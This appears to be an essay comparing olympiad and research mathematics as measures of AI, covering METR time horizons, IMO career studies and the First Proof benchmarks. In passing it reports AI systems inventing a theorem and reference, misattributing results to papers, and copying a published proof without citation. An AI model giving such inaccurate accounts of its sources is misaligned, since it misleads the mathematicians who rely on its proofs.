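Mathematicians often tell contestants that olympiads are very different from research. Chen (2016), in *Against the research vs olympiads mantra*, agrees but wishes people would stop saying it. The remark explains little by itself, because plenty of mathematicians do research by solving problems. Khovanova and Stanley (2009), in *Problem Solving and Research*, give Paul Erdős as an example. For judging AI, the differences that matter most are what the solver knows before starting and how long the work takes.

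### What a contestant knows before starting

| | Olympiad problem | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A statement to be proved is true | The statement may be false |
| Solvability | A strong student can solve it in about 90 minutes | It may be out of reach for decades |
| Tools | School-level mathematics | Specialised theory, perhaps theory that doesn't exist yet |
| Wording | Complete, precise and recently checked by experts | Possibly vague, badly posed or missing an assumption |
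| Progress | A full solution is at most a few pages away | Months of work may lead nowhere |

A contestant who has to prove a statement never needs to look for a counterexample, but a researcher does. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that two, three or four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power. For two centuries, anyone who tried to prove this was looking for a proof that didn't exist. Then in 1966 a computer search found that

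27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A solver can deal with this by trying both to prove and to disprove the statement, as AlphaProof did in training. That roughly doubles the work, which is a small increase compared with the others.

A contestant can infer from the time limit that a fairly short solution almost certainly exists, which greatly narrows the search. If a solver has five plausible moves at each step, there are 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, sequences of ten moves, but 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, sequences of thirty. A contestant deep in an ugly calculation can therefore reasonably turn back and look for a much shorter solution. A researcher has no such limit, and so can't easily tell whether an approach is wrong or needs another year.

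This count also assumes that the solver can list the possible moves. That is nearly true in a contest, where the standard techniques fit in a few textbooks, but in research the necessary move may be a theory that nobody has developed. Even existing theory takes years to learn. In an essay for Scientific American, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. Language models have an advantage over the young Buzzard here, since their training data covers far more theory than any student has read.

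The precise wording of an olympiad problem also provides hints. The problem rarely contains a condition that the solution doesn't need, so a contestant who hasn't used one knows where to look. A research conjecture may include an unnecessary condition or lack one that would make it true. The researcher therefore has to search for the right statement as well as its proof.

One advantage of research is that partial results count. *Reflection on my high school Math* describes an olympiad problem as standing alone, while a research problem grows out of earlier work and people solve it little by little. But a partial result can be correct and publishable without bringing the full solution any closer, so a solver that learns from success has little to learn from until somebody solves the whole problem.

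Some research problems are more like contest problems than others. *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?* (Smirnov, 2011) finds both similarities and differences between the two kinds, using problems about numbers or colours arranged on graphs. Some of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved have short, precise statements like those on an olympiad paper, but nobody knew beforehand whether they were solvable.

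### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

In about 1637, Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. This claim, known as Fermat's Last Theorem, is as easy to state as any contest problem. Mathematicians proved it for many values of *n*, but for three centuries nobody found an approach that worked for every *n* greater than 2.

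The successful approach began with a change of question. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution with a prime exponent *p* would produce a very strange elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation:

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a<sup>p</sup>*)(*x* + *b<sup>p</sup>*).

Mathematicians had already conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve could not correspond to one. Proving the conjecture, or just the part covering curves like Frey's, would therefore prove Fermat's theorem.

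Andrew Wiles heard of this and spent the next seven years on that part of the conjecture, mostly in secret. Many experts thought it was out of reach. He announced a proof in June 1993, but checking exposed a serious gap. Wiles worked on the gap for about a year, much of that time with his former student Richard Taylor, and was close to giving up. In September 1994 he realised that a method he had abandoned years earlier could replace the faulty part. The proof appeared in 1995 in two papers totalling about 130 pages.

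Almost every row of the table applies to Fermat's Last Theorem. Nothing in the original statement suggested that elliptic curves were relevant, and the theory Wiles needed was partly new. For years he could not have known whether he was close. He thought he had finished in the summer of 1993, but he was wrong. In a lecture at the 2001 IMO, Wiles compared going from contests to research with going from a sprint to a marathon.

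### From 100 minutes to a working year

When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal score, he listed four mathematical tests in order of how long the best people take to solve a problem. Problems in each test take about ten times as long as those in the one before. The lower half of this table extends his list, using the working month of 167 hours and the working year of 2,000 hours from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

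| Minutes | Equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 seconds | GSM8K, a set of school word problems |
| 1 | | MATH |
| 10 | | AIME |
| 100 | | IMO |
| 1,000 | 17 hours, or two working days | |
| 10,000 | 167 hours, or one working month | |
| 100,000 | 1,667 hours, or ten working months | |

Multiplying the time for an olympiad problem by ten three more times thus gives most of a working year. A sample problem from Garre and colleagues, which an expert expected to take 40 to 50 hours, falls between the first and second of these steps. If Wiles worked 2,000 hours in each of his eight years, he spent 960,000 minutes, almost exactly ten times the last entry in the table.

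The later steps may not be the same size as the earlier ones, even though the regular spacing makes the remaining distance look routine after AI covered three factors of ten by 2025. This is an empirical question, and the best data on it come from software.

### Time horizons and whether they apply to mathematics

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, turned this kind of ladder into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

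log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. The model's 50% *time horizon* is the value of *t* at which *p* = 0.5. It measures how hard the tasks are, in human time, and not how long the model can keep working. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At that rate, a factor of 1,000 would take nearly six years. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take just over three.

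METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to contest mathematics. On MATH and AIME-style questions, horizons were roughly one to three hours, similar to those for software, and on the AIME-style questions they doubled about every three months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a long horizon in mathematics may have a short one elsewhere.

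The mathematical figures are rough. METR had no timings of people on the AIME-style questions, so it estimated the times from the length of the exam, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The questions in both tests also take much less time than the horizons METR derived from them.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If mathematics has a similar flat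 stretch, Wei's ladder makes past progress look more even than it was.

A time horizon is harder to define for research because it requires a human completion time for each task, which METR usually gets by averaging successful attempts. An open problem has had no successful attempts, so it can't be ranked by human time. Even after someone solves a problem, the time depends on whose work is counted. Wiles's eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem leave out the work of Frey, Ribet and everyone else whose theory he used. A specialist who knows that theory today could prove in an afternoon many results that would once have taken years.

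Long software tasks have much the same problem. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns against speculating about horizons of months or years. All of METR's tasks at that time were self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve other people, and METR had only estimates of human time for most of its longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is just below the first new step on the extended ladder.

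Tasks of the same length also differ in how easily someone can check the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google found for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models did better than models from a year earlier. Running a research programme is closer to these open-ended tasks than to the checkable benchmarks, which are more like proving a stated theorem.

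### A hundred steps at 99% reliability

Longer work also gives errors more chances to creep in. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each of which depends on the ones before, and a system gets each step right with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole proof is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting all of 1,000 steps right, if its errors are independent. For an even chance, it would need to be 99.93% reliable on each step.

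Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether METR's data fit a model in which the success rate halves every time the task grows by a fixed length. If they do, a system's 80% horizon should be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures, quoted in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), were about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. That is close to the predicted ratio, but one system's figures can't establish the pattern.

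Checking each step before going on changes the result a great deal:

| After each step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| The check catches 90% of errors, and the system retries until a step passes | 90% |
| The check catches every error, and the system gets one second try | 99% |

These figures assume that the check never rejects a correct step and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. The second assumption matters more, because if a proof needs one idea that the system can't find, retrying won't help, though a reliable check still shows where the gap is.

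Without an outside check, an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Garre and colleagues describe a model that had to count certain algebraic structures. The model misread the conditions, invented a classification theorem and a reference for it, and used the theorem to calculate an answer of 2²⁹⁹. The later steps looked orderly, but the result was wrong by orders of magnitude. No model of early 2026, including this one, solved more than 6% of that benchmark on a single attempt.

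Asking a model to check itself is only a partial remedy. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which models changed some correct answers to wrong ones when prompted to reconsider. In other experiments it cites, models that answered without extended reasoning were more likely to make errors after earlier ones, but Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate over 100 turns when it reasoned first.

The multiplication is also too pessimistic because it assumes that any wrong step ruins the proof. Mathematicians often repair a faulty proof without starting again. Wiles, for example, spent a year fixing the gap in his proof but kept most of it.

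### Litt's obstacles, Riehl's objections and the replies

Willison (2025) quotes the reaction of Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to the gold medals in July 2025. Litt called them impressive but thought they obviously didn't show that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near. He noted that IMO contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as obstacles to autonomous research, and thought many of them also kept AI from doing other jobs. He allowed that some or all of them might soon be solved. Sixteen months later, as Liu recounts, a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

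In her essay, Riehl makes a similar contrast between nine hours and nine years. Like Tao, she objects that AI systems can submit the best of several solutions, but this objection hardly applies to research, where nobody limits the number of attempts.

Riehl's objection about errors is more serious. In her experience, chatbots tend to be right about standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier. Every model she had asked made the same mistake about idempotents (operations that have no further effect when repeated), assuming that they behave in weak infinite-dimensional categories as they do in ordinary ones. Neither retrying nor taking a vote among models can be relied on to catch a mistake they all make. Riehl would trust an AI proof that she couldn't verify herself only if it were formal. Proofs in Lean meet that condition, and Lean would reject one that relied on the false assumption,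 provided that someone had first defined these categories correctly in Lean. It also prevents errors from accumulating, which is presumably what Litt had in mind when he listed consistency.

Splitting a project into lemmas makes long context less of a problem. To use a lemma, a solver needs its statement but not its proof, so a system can prove each one in a fresh session and keep only the results. In principle, a project of 100,000 minutes might become 1,000 lemmas of 100 minutes, each about as long as an olympiad problem. However, METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because work that splits so easily is not long in METR's sense. Someone still has to find the split, which is what Litt means by planning. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that took over three centuries. AlphaProof Nexus found such splits for some hard claims, but many of its unsuccessful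 attempts failed at this step.

Parallel search can replace elapsed time to a similar extent, as it did in NVIDIA's olympiad system. But if a tenth of a 1,667-hour project has to be done in order, because each result determines what to try next, that part takes 167 hours at human speed, however many copies of the system are running. Machines can shorten it by working faster, and METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks the agents complete. So Litt's months and years are a poor guide to how long a machine would need, although they indicate how many dependent decisions the work contains.

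Training data is scarce at the frontier of mathematics, almost by definition. AlphaProof partly got around this by practising on variants of a problem, which produced new data and a clear reward for each proof. The method works best where the definitions already exist, because rewards are clear only once there is a statement to prove. Lean can confirm that a lemma is correct, but its check doesn't reward choosing a lemma that turns out to matter two years later.

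## Whether olympiad success predicts research success in people

Despite these differences, students who do well at the IMO are unusually likely to become leading research mathematicians. The best evidence comes from the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, who traced the careers of contestants from 20 years of the competition.

### What became of 4,710 contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed everyone who competed between 1981 and 2000, using only the last attempt of those who competed more than once. They looked for each person in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run database of doctorates, and counted their publications and citations up to 2015 in MathSciNet, an index of mathematical literature. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), which is an honour in the field, and who had won the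 Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, awarded every four years to at most four people under 40.

For each outcome *Y*, they then estimated the number *β* in

*Y* = *β* × (IMO score) + (effect of the year) + (effect of the country) + error.

So *β* is the average difference that goes with one more point, after allowing for the year of the contest and the contestant's country.

| Outcome | All contestants | Difference per extra point |
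|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 7% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Publications | about 3 each | 2.6% |
| Citations | about 35 each | 4.3% |
| Speaker at the ICM | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points |

Contestants who score ten points higher are about 10 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate. Points on the hardest problems predict later achievement better than points on the easier ones. But most contestants never become research mathematicians. Scores alone account for only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, so they predict averages much better than individual careers.

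The study's best-known figure is that an IMO gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten university. That figure covers only the 145 gold medallists who earned doctorates in mathematics. Counting all of the roughly 380 contestants who won gold would lower the ratio to about twenty. The numbers of people are also very small. A share of 0.2% of the contestants is about nine people, and one Fields Medal more or less among the 145 would change their rate by 0.7 percentage points. The advantage is surely large, but the factor of fifty is not a precise estimate of it.

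### Talent, practice and encouragement

A medal might itself help a career, for example by getting a student into a better university. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who just reached the score for a better medal with those who just missed it, since the two groups should be almost equally able. Those who got the better medal were 1.4 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. This result makes a large effect of medals unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect of earlier encouragement, such as attention from the coaches who picked the team.

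The link between scores and research output holds even among contestants who earned doctorates in mathematics, so it doesn't arise only because more high scorers choose mathematics as a career. In this group, each extra point is associated with about 2.4% more publications and 4% more citations. The figures are 1.7% and 2.8% when the comparison is between people who competed in the same year and earned their doctorates at the same university.

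The study can't separate natural ability from practice. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's capacity to solve problems, wherever it came from. The study also can't separate ability from interest, because a student who loves mathematics will probably practise more for the contest and be more likely to stay in the field.

Even among people, the same score leads to very different amounts of research depending on the contestant's circumstances. At the same score, contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries, a gap as large as that associated with a difference of about 14 points on the exam. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), a later study of IMO medallists, found that those who moved to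 the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries. Some of that gap may arise because American universities choose the most promising applicants.

Smaller studies can make the link look stronger than it is. *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?* (Gasser, 2019) found that seven of the eight members of Hungary's team stayed in mathematics for life. Gasser chose that team because it was the most successful that year, and it came from a country with a strong mathematical tradition.

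### Leading mathematicians without olympiad medals

About half of the Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2018 went to former IMO medallists. In 2026, two of the four winners, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won IMO gold, according to the IMO (2026). The other two, John Pardon and Hong Wang, are not on its list of former contestants. So an olympiad record is common among the best mathematicians but not necessary, as Agarwal and Gaule stress. Some people dislike contests, and others become interested in mathematics later.

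*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) seems to go further and suggest that early success hardly matters. It reviews data on nearly 35,000 adult top performers in science, music, sport and chess. It reports, for instance, that the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults are nearly 90% different people, and that those who reached the very top had often done worse when young than those who ended up just below them.

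Success as a junior can predict success as an adult very strongly even if the 90% figure is correct. Suppose there are 10,000 young players, and two of the ten best juniors later become two of the ten best adults. The two groups then contain 18 people, 16 of whom (89%) belong to only one group. But a top junior has a 2 in 10 chance of becoming a top adult, which is about 250 times the 8 in 9,990 chance that any other player has.

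The finding about the very top may partly reflect whom the researchers studied. People who reach the top without early success must have had some other advantage, so comparing only people at the top can make early success look useless or even harmful. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* shows this with simulations and with data from chess and athletics. Agarwal and Gaule largely avoid the problem because they started with contestants and followed all of them.

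Mathematicians who excelled at both contests and research tend to describe them as related but different. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, a collection of quotations, includes a 2003 interview in which Tao recalls that as a child he imagined mathematicians might spend their time devising and solving olympiad problems. He warns young people that the profession may be quite different from what they expect. Thurston, also quoted there, compares contests to spelling bees. He says good spelling has some connection with good writing, but a champion speller may not become a good writer, and some good writers spell badly.

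Timothy Gowers, who won IMO gold in 1981 and later a Fields Medal, thinks that research problems differ from olympiad problems in more than the advanced theory they require. *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?* (Gowers, 2011) uses the example of Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. One classic contest-style problem is to prove that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ann, one of the six, either knows at least three of the others or is a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio with her, or all three are strangers to each other. The other case works the same way.

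A researcher would then ask how many people are needed to guarantee a group of *k* instead of three. Paul Erdős and George Szekeres showed in 1935 that roughly 4<sup>*k*</sup> are enough, and no one managed to replace the 4 with a smaller number until 2023. Although the question follows naturally from the contest problem, answering it is a different kind of work.

IMO 2020's *Exclusive Interview of the Day* introduces another person who excelled at both, Stanislav Smirnov, who had two perfect IMO scores before winning a Fields Medal. Chen is less interested in the connection and compares contests and research to ping-pong and tennis. A ping-pong champion may be better than average at tennis, but shouldn't be expected to be world-class. This is a fair defence of enjoying contests for their own sake, but it is probably too pessimistic as a prediction, because Agarwal and Gaule found that the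 medallists' lead over other mathematicians was largest for ICM talks and Fields Medals.

### The same score from a person and from a machine

Papers on AI sometimes cite these human careers when explaining why the IMO is a good test. Huang and Yang repeat the factor of fifty before calling the IMO a leading benchmark of mathematical reasoning in language models. *CombiBench* (2025), a benchmark of combinatorics problems, mentions that many Fields medallists took part in the IMO. Neither paper claims that the human odds apply to a model, but a reader could easily get that impression.

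One objection to judging AI by olympiad scores is that a student's score predicts research success partly because of the student's other traits and experience. Someone who wins gold at 17 has usually spent years on mathematics out of curiosity and has learned to persist with a problem for days. The same person then spends several more years learning advanced theory. A machine can earn the score without that history, so the score may not predict the same things about it.

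Psychologists have a name for the property at issue. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if equally able members of either group can expect equal scores. A simple model shows what happens without it. Suppose that a score is the sum of general reasoning ability *A* and the benefit of contest practice *K*, and that the two vary independently. When one contestant scores a point higher than another, the best linear estimate of the difference in their reasoning ability is

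Var(*A*) / (Var(*A*) + Var(*K*)),

where Var measures how much each quantity varies within the group. Students have only a few years to practise, so let Var(*A*) be 4 and Var(*K*) be 1. Each extra point then indicates 0.8 points of extra ability. Some AI systems practise on millions of problems and others on far fewer, so let Var(*K*) be 36 for machines. An extra point now indicates only 0.1 points of ability. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same exam could be informative about students and nearly useless for machines.

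Results on individual problems give a rough check of whether the exam measures the same ability in students and machines. If it does, problems that are harder for students should usually be harder for machines. AlphaProof broke this pattern in 2024, when it solved problem 6 but missed problem 5, which students found much easier. In 2026 the weaker language models mostly missed the problems that students found hardest. The exam now looks closer to measuring the same ability in both, although students and machines could find the same problems hard for different reasons.

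### The case for a shared reasoning ability

Defenders of the IMO as a test can answer that proving a hard lemma in research and solving a hard contest problem draw on the same ability, in a person or a machine. Two of Agarwal and Gaule's findings fit this view. Scores on the hardest problems best predict research success, and IMO scores still predict it among people who did their doctorates at the same university, whose later training should differ less.

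Studies of gifted children give some further support. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes an American study, begun in 1971, of more than 5,000 talented young people. The researchers found most of them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for much older students. According to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, gifted students earn doctorates, publish, obtain patents and gain university tenure at two to eight times the general rate. Even among the most gifted, more aptitude seems to help. Few children that age have trained for the SAT as contestants train for the IMO, so special practice is a less likely explanation, though interest and family support remain possible ones.

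A machine may also have substitutes for some of what helps a student succeed in research. Training data can replace years of study, and a harness can keep a model working on a problem for as long as someone pays for the computing. Curiosity is harder to replace, because it helps a mathematician decide what to work on. The correlation between olympiad and research success in people is therefore a better guide to whether a machine can prove statements that others have formulated than to whether it can find good questions.

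Data on people can't settle whether a shared ability drives success in both olympiads and research, because ability, interest and years of study so often go together. With AI models, developers can change one thing at a time. They could train one copy of a model on olympiad problems and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then give both copies research questions from fields that neither had practised. The olympiad-trained copy should do better if a shared ability drives both kinds of success, but about as well as the other copy if the training mainly teaches contest techniques.

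It would also help to compare systems that reached the same olympiad score by different methods. The method may matter, since AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine Erdős problems that a general language model working in Lean solved. But the language model was also much newer, which could also explain the difference.

Researchers could now repeat Agarwal and Gaule's regression with AI models instead of students, using scores on unpublished research questions as the outcome. They would have to control for each model's release date and computing power, since newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. A few companies build most of the leading models with similar methods and data, so fifty models would provide much less independent evidence than fifty students. Several systems now score a perfect 42 on the IMO, so the score can't predict which of them will do better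 at research.

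## Tests on research problems with unpublished solutions

A problem that a mathematician has solved without yet publishing the solution is an unusually good test of AI. The mathematician knows the answer and roughly how hard it was to find, so experts can grade an attempt. The answer has never been online, so a system cannot recall it from training or look it up. Failure is also more informative than on an open problem, which may be too hard for anyone.

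The best-known test of this kind is First Proof, which posed three batches of ten problems in 2026. The batches are small because such problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable ones a year, and a problem can't be reused once its solution is published.

### The first batch

The eleven founders of First Proof took the first ten problems from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Each problem had a proof of about five pages or less. The founders tried roughly twenty candidates on models from Google and OpenAI, and kept only those for which the models found no existing answer. These trials carried a small risk of exposing the problems, because Google stored the chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty, although the founders had opted out of letting the companies train on them.

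In February 2026 the founders posted the problems with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later. Anyone could enter. Nobody checked how much people had helped the systems, and there was no marking scheme, only an online discussion. Together, the entrants solved at least six of the ten problems.

That figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI described its entry as a fast sprint that fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. For some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts. Tao had objected to this practice in the olympiad results, and it matters more here because choosing the right research proof takes an expert.

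### The second batch

For the second batch, seventeen mathematicians supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no data. In trials in April, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved none of the ten problems. The organisers had also dropped two candidate problems because the models showed that both followed quickly from published results, so the batch was biased towards problems that were hard for those models.

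This time First Proof ran the systems itself. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human input, and could download papers. Three of the four systems were harnesses built by university teams.

| System | Main model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
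| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, which were labelled with animal names to hide their origin. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors then rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Revisions were minor if a referee would trust another expert to fix the error without checking the result. A correct proof could not fail for bad writing alone. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

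Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but no system solved all seven. ProofCouncil came closest, and it submitted nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved that problem, since plain ChatGPT did. This is presumably why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, puts the best score at "six or seven". Momus also had technical faults, so its result may be weak evidence about Gemini.

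The harnesses' extra solutions were expensive. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own account, compares its harness with ChatGPT on the nine problems that both answered. The harness solved six, at an average cost of about $350 per problem attempted, and ChatGPT solved four, at about $12 per problem attempted.

The contributors had also written down beforehand how long the work took, or how long it should take. Their estimates predicted the results poorly:

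| Problem | Estimated human time | Systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | 0 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four or five weeks | 1 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four or five months | 2 |

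ChatGPT solved problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months, at a cost of $11, while no system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem that had taken two weeks. Part of the explanation is that the months spent on problem 6 included working out what to prove, whereas the systems were given the finished statement. The two mathematicians began with a conjecture in 2020, proved a special case, and realised only in 2023 that they could prove something stronger.

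The referees repeatedly found solutions that explained routine steps in great detail and the hard one only briefly, sometimes with a reference to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that was almost the same as the problem. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

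ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 was among the best work. It took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

### A Möbius band made of triangles

Problem 2 shows what passing and failing looked like. You make a Möbius band by giving one end of a strip of paper a half twist and joining it to the other end. This is easy with a long strip, but a short one runs into itself. If the strip is 1 unit wide, how short can it be?

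A row of three equilateral triangles suggests the answer. If their height is 1, their sides are 2/√3, and together they form a strip with slanted ends and an average length of

3 × 1/√3 = √3 ≈ 1.73.

Folding along the two creases stacks the triangles and brings the ends together with the required twist. This band is squashed flat, but slightly longer strips can form bands that don't touch themselves. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the strip must be longer than √3. Richard Schwartz proved the conjecture in a paper published in 2025, after working on it off and on for about four years.

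For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper strip with one made of flat triangles, each with one edge on the strip's border. In the finished band, border edges must be shorter than they were on the strip, and all other edges longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit, by showing that no strip of that length or less works and that some strips only slightly longer do. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply because it is about paper that can't stretch. A solver has to find a new proof or recognise that the old one can be translated.

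Momus failed to solve the problem. It applied Schwartz's theorem to the new bands anyway, which in effect assumed what it had to prove. For the other half, it gave a vague description but no construction. The submission included an admission that it was incomplete, and the editors rejected it.

ProofCouncil passed with minor revisions. The first half of its proof adapts Schwartz's paper, in places line by line, and uses the same labels for the same points, but never cites it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper immediately for this. The second half builds a suitable band from six triangles. This construction surprised and impressed the referees, although they had to work it out without any diagrams.

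The other two successful systems also translated Schwartz's argument. An unpublished solution can therefore closely resemble a published proof, and the systems did best when it did. Mathematicians often notice that a proof carries over to new objects and make it work there, but doing this is weaker evidence of original thinking than ProofCouncil's new approach to problem 5.

### The third batch and its penalty for wrong proofs

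In October 2026 First Proof raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages and tested five systems, again allowing 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human input. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives all five results.

| System | Models | Problems solved |
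|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | On its own | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Referees scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. The correctness score ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed an average of at least 0.5 to count as correct. The negative marks were new. First Proof (2026) introduced them so that systems would rather give no answer than a wrong one. Suppose a sound proof earns 1, a worthless one −1 and no answer 0. A system that is right with probability *q* can then expect

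*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

from answering, so it should answer only if *q* is above one half. Siege left some problems unanswered. That protected it from negative marks, but it makes a count of solved problems a harsh measure of Siege.

Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil solved three that GPT-6 Astra missed, but failed on one, about geodesics, that Astra solved. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean also used Astra, and it solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, this apparently counts the problem it lost to server errors as solved.

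Costs fell sharply. Astra's whole run cost $36, about $5 per problem solved, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. The writing improved less, and referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

Assembling thirty specialists for two days to grade solutions is slow, but models are not yet a safe substitute. On the second batch, Jiang and colleagues ran a version of their harness, Ansatz, in which AI workers reviewed their own intermediate results. The workers rejected 3 of 831. When a fresh copy of the model re-examined 206 of the accepted results, it rejected 20. The full version of Ansatz has a separate AI checker, which accepted solutions to nine problems in the third batch. No expert has graded those solutions, so they don't show that Ansatz performs as well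 as ProofCouncil.

### Why the batches don't add up to thirty problems

It is tempting to combine the three batches into one larger test, but they measured different things.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages | Up to 8 pages | Up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Unverified | None | None |
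| Marking | Informal discussion | Four verdicts | Scores from −1 to 1 |
| Solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

The difficulty of the problems also changed as models improved, because the organisers chose the early batches after testing candidate problems on the models then available. A problem that the best models could not solve in January may have been too easy to include by April.

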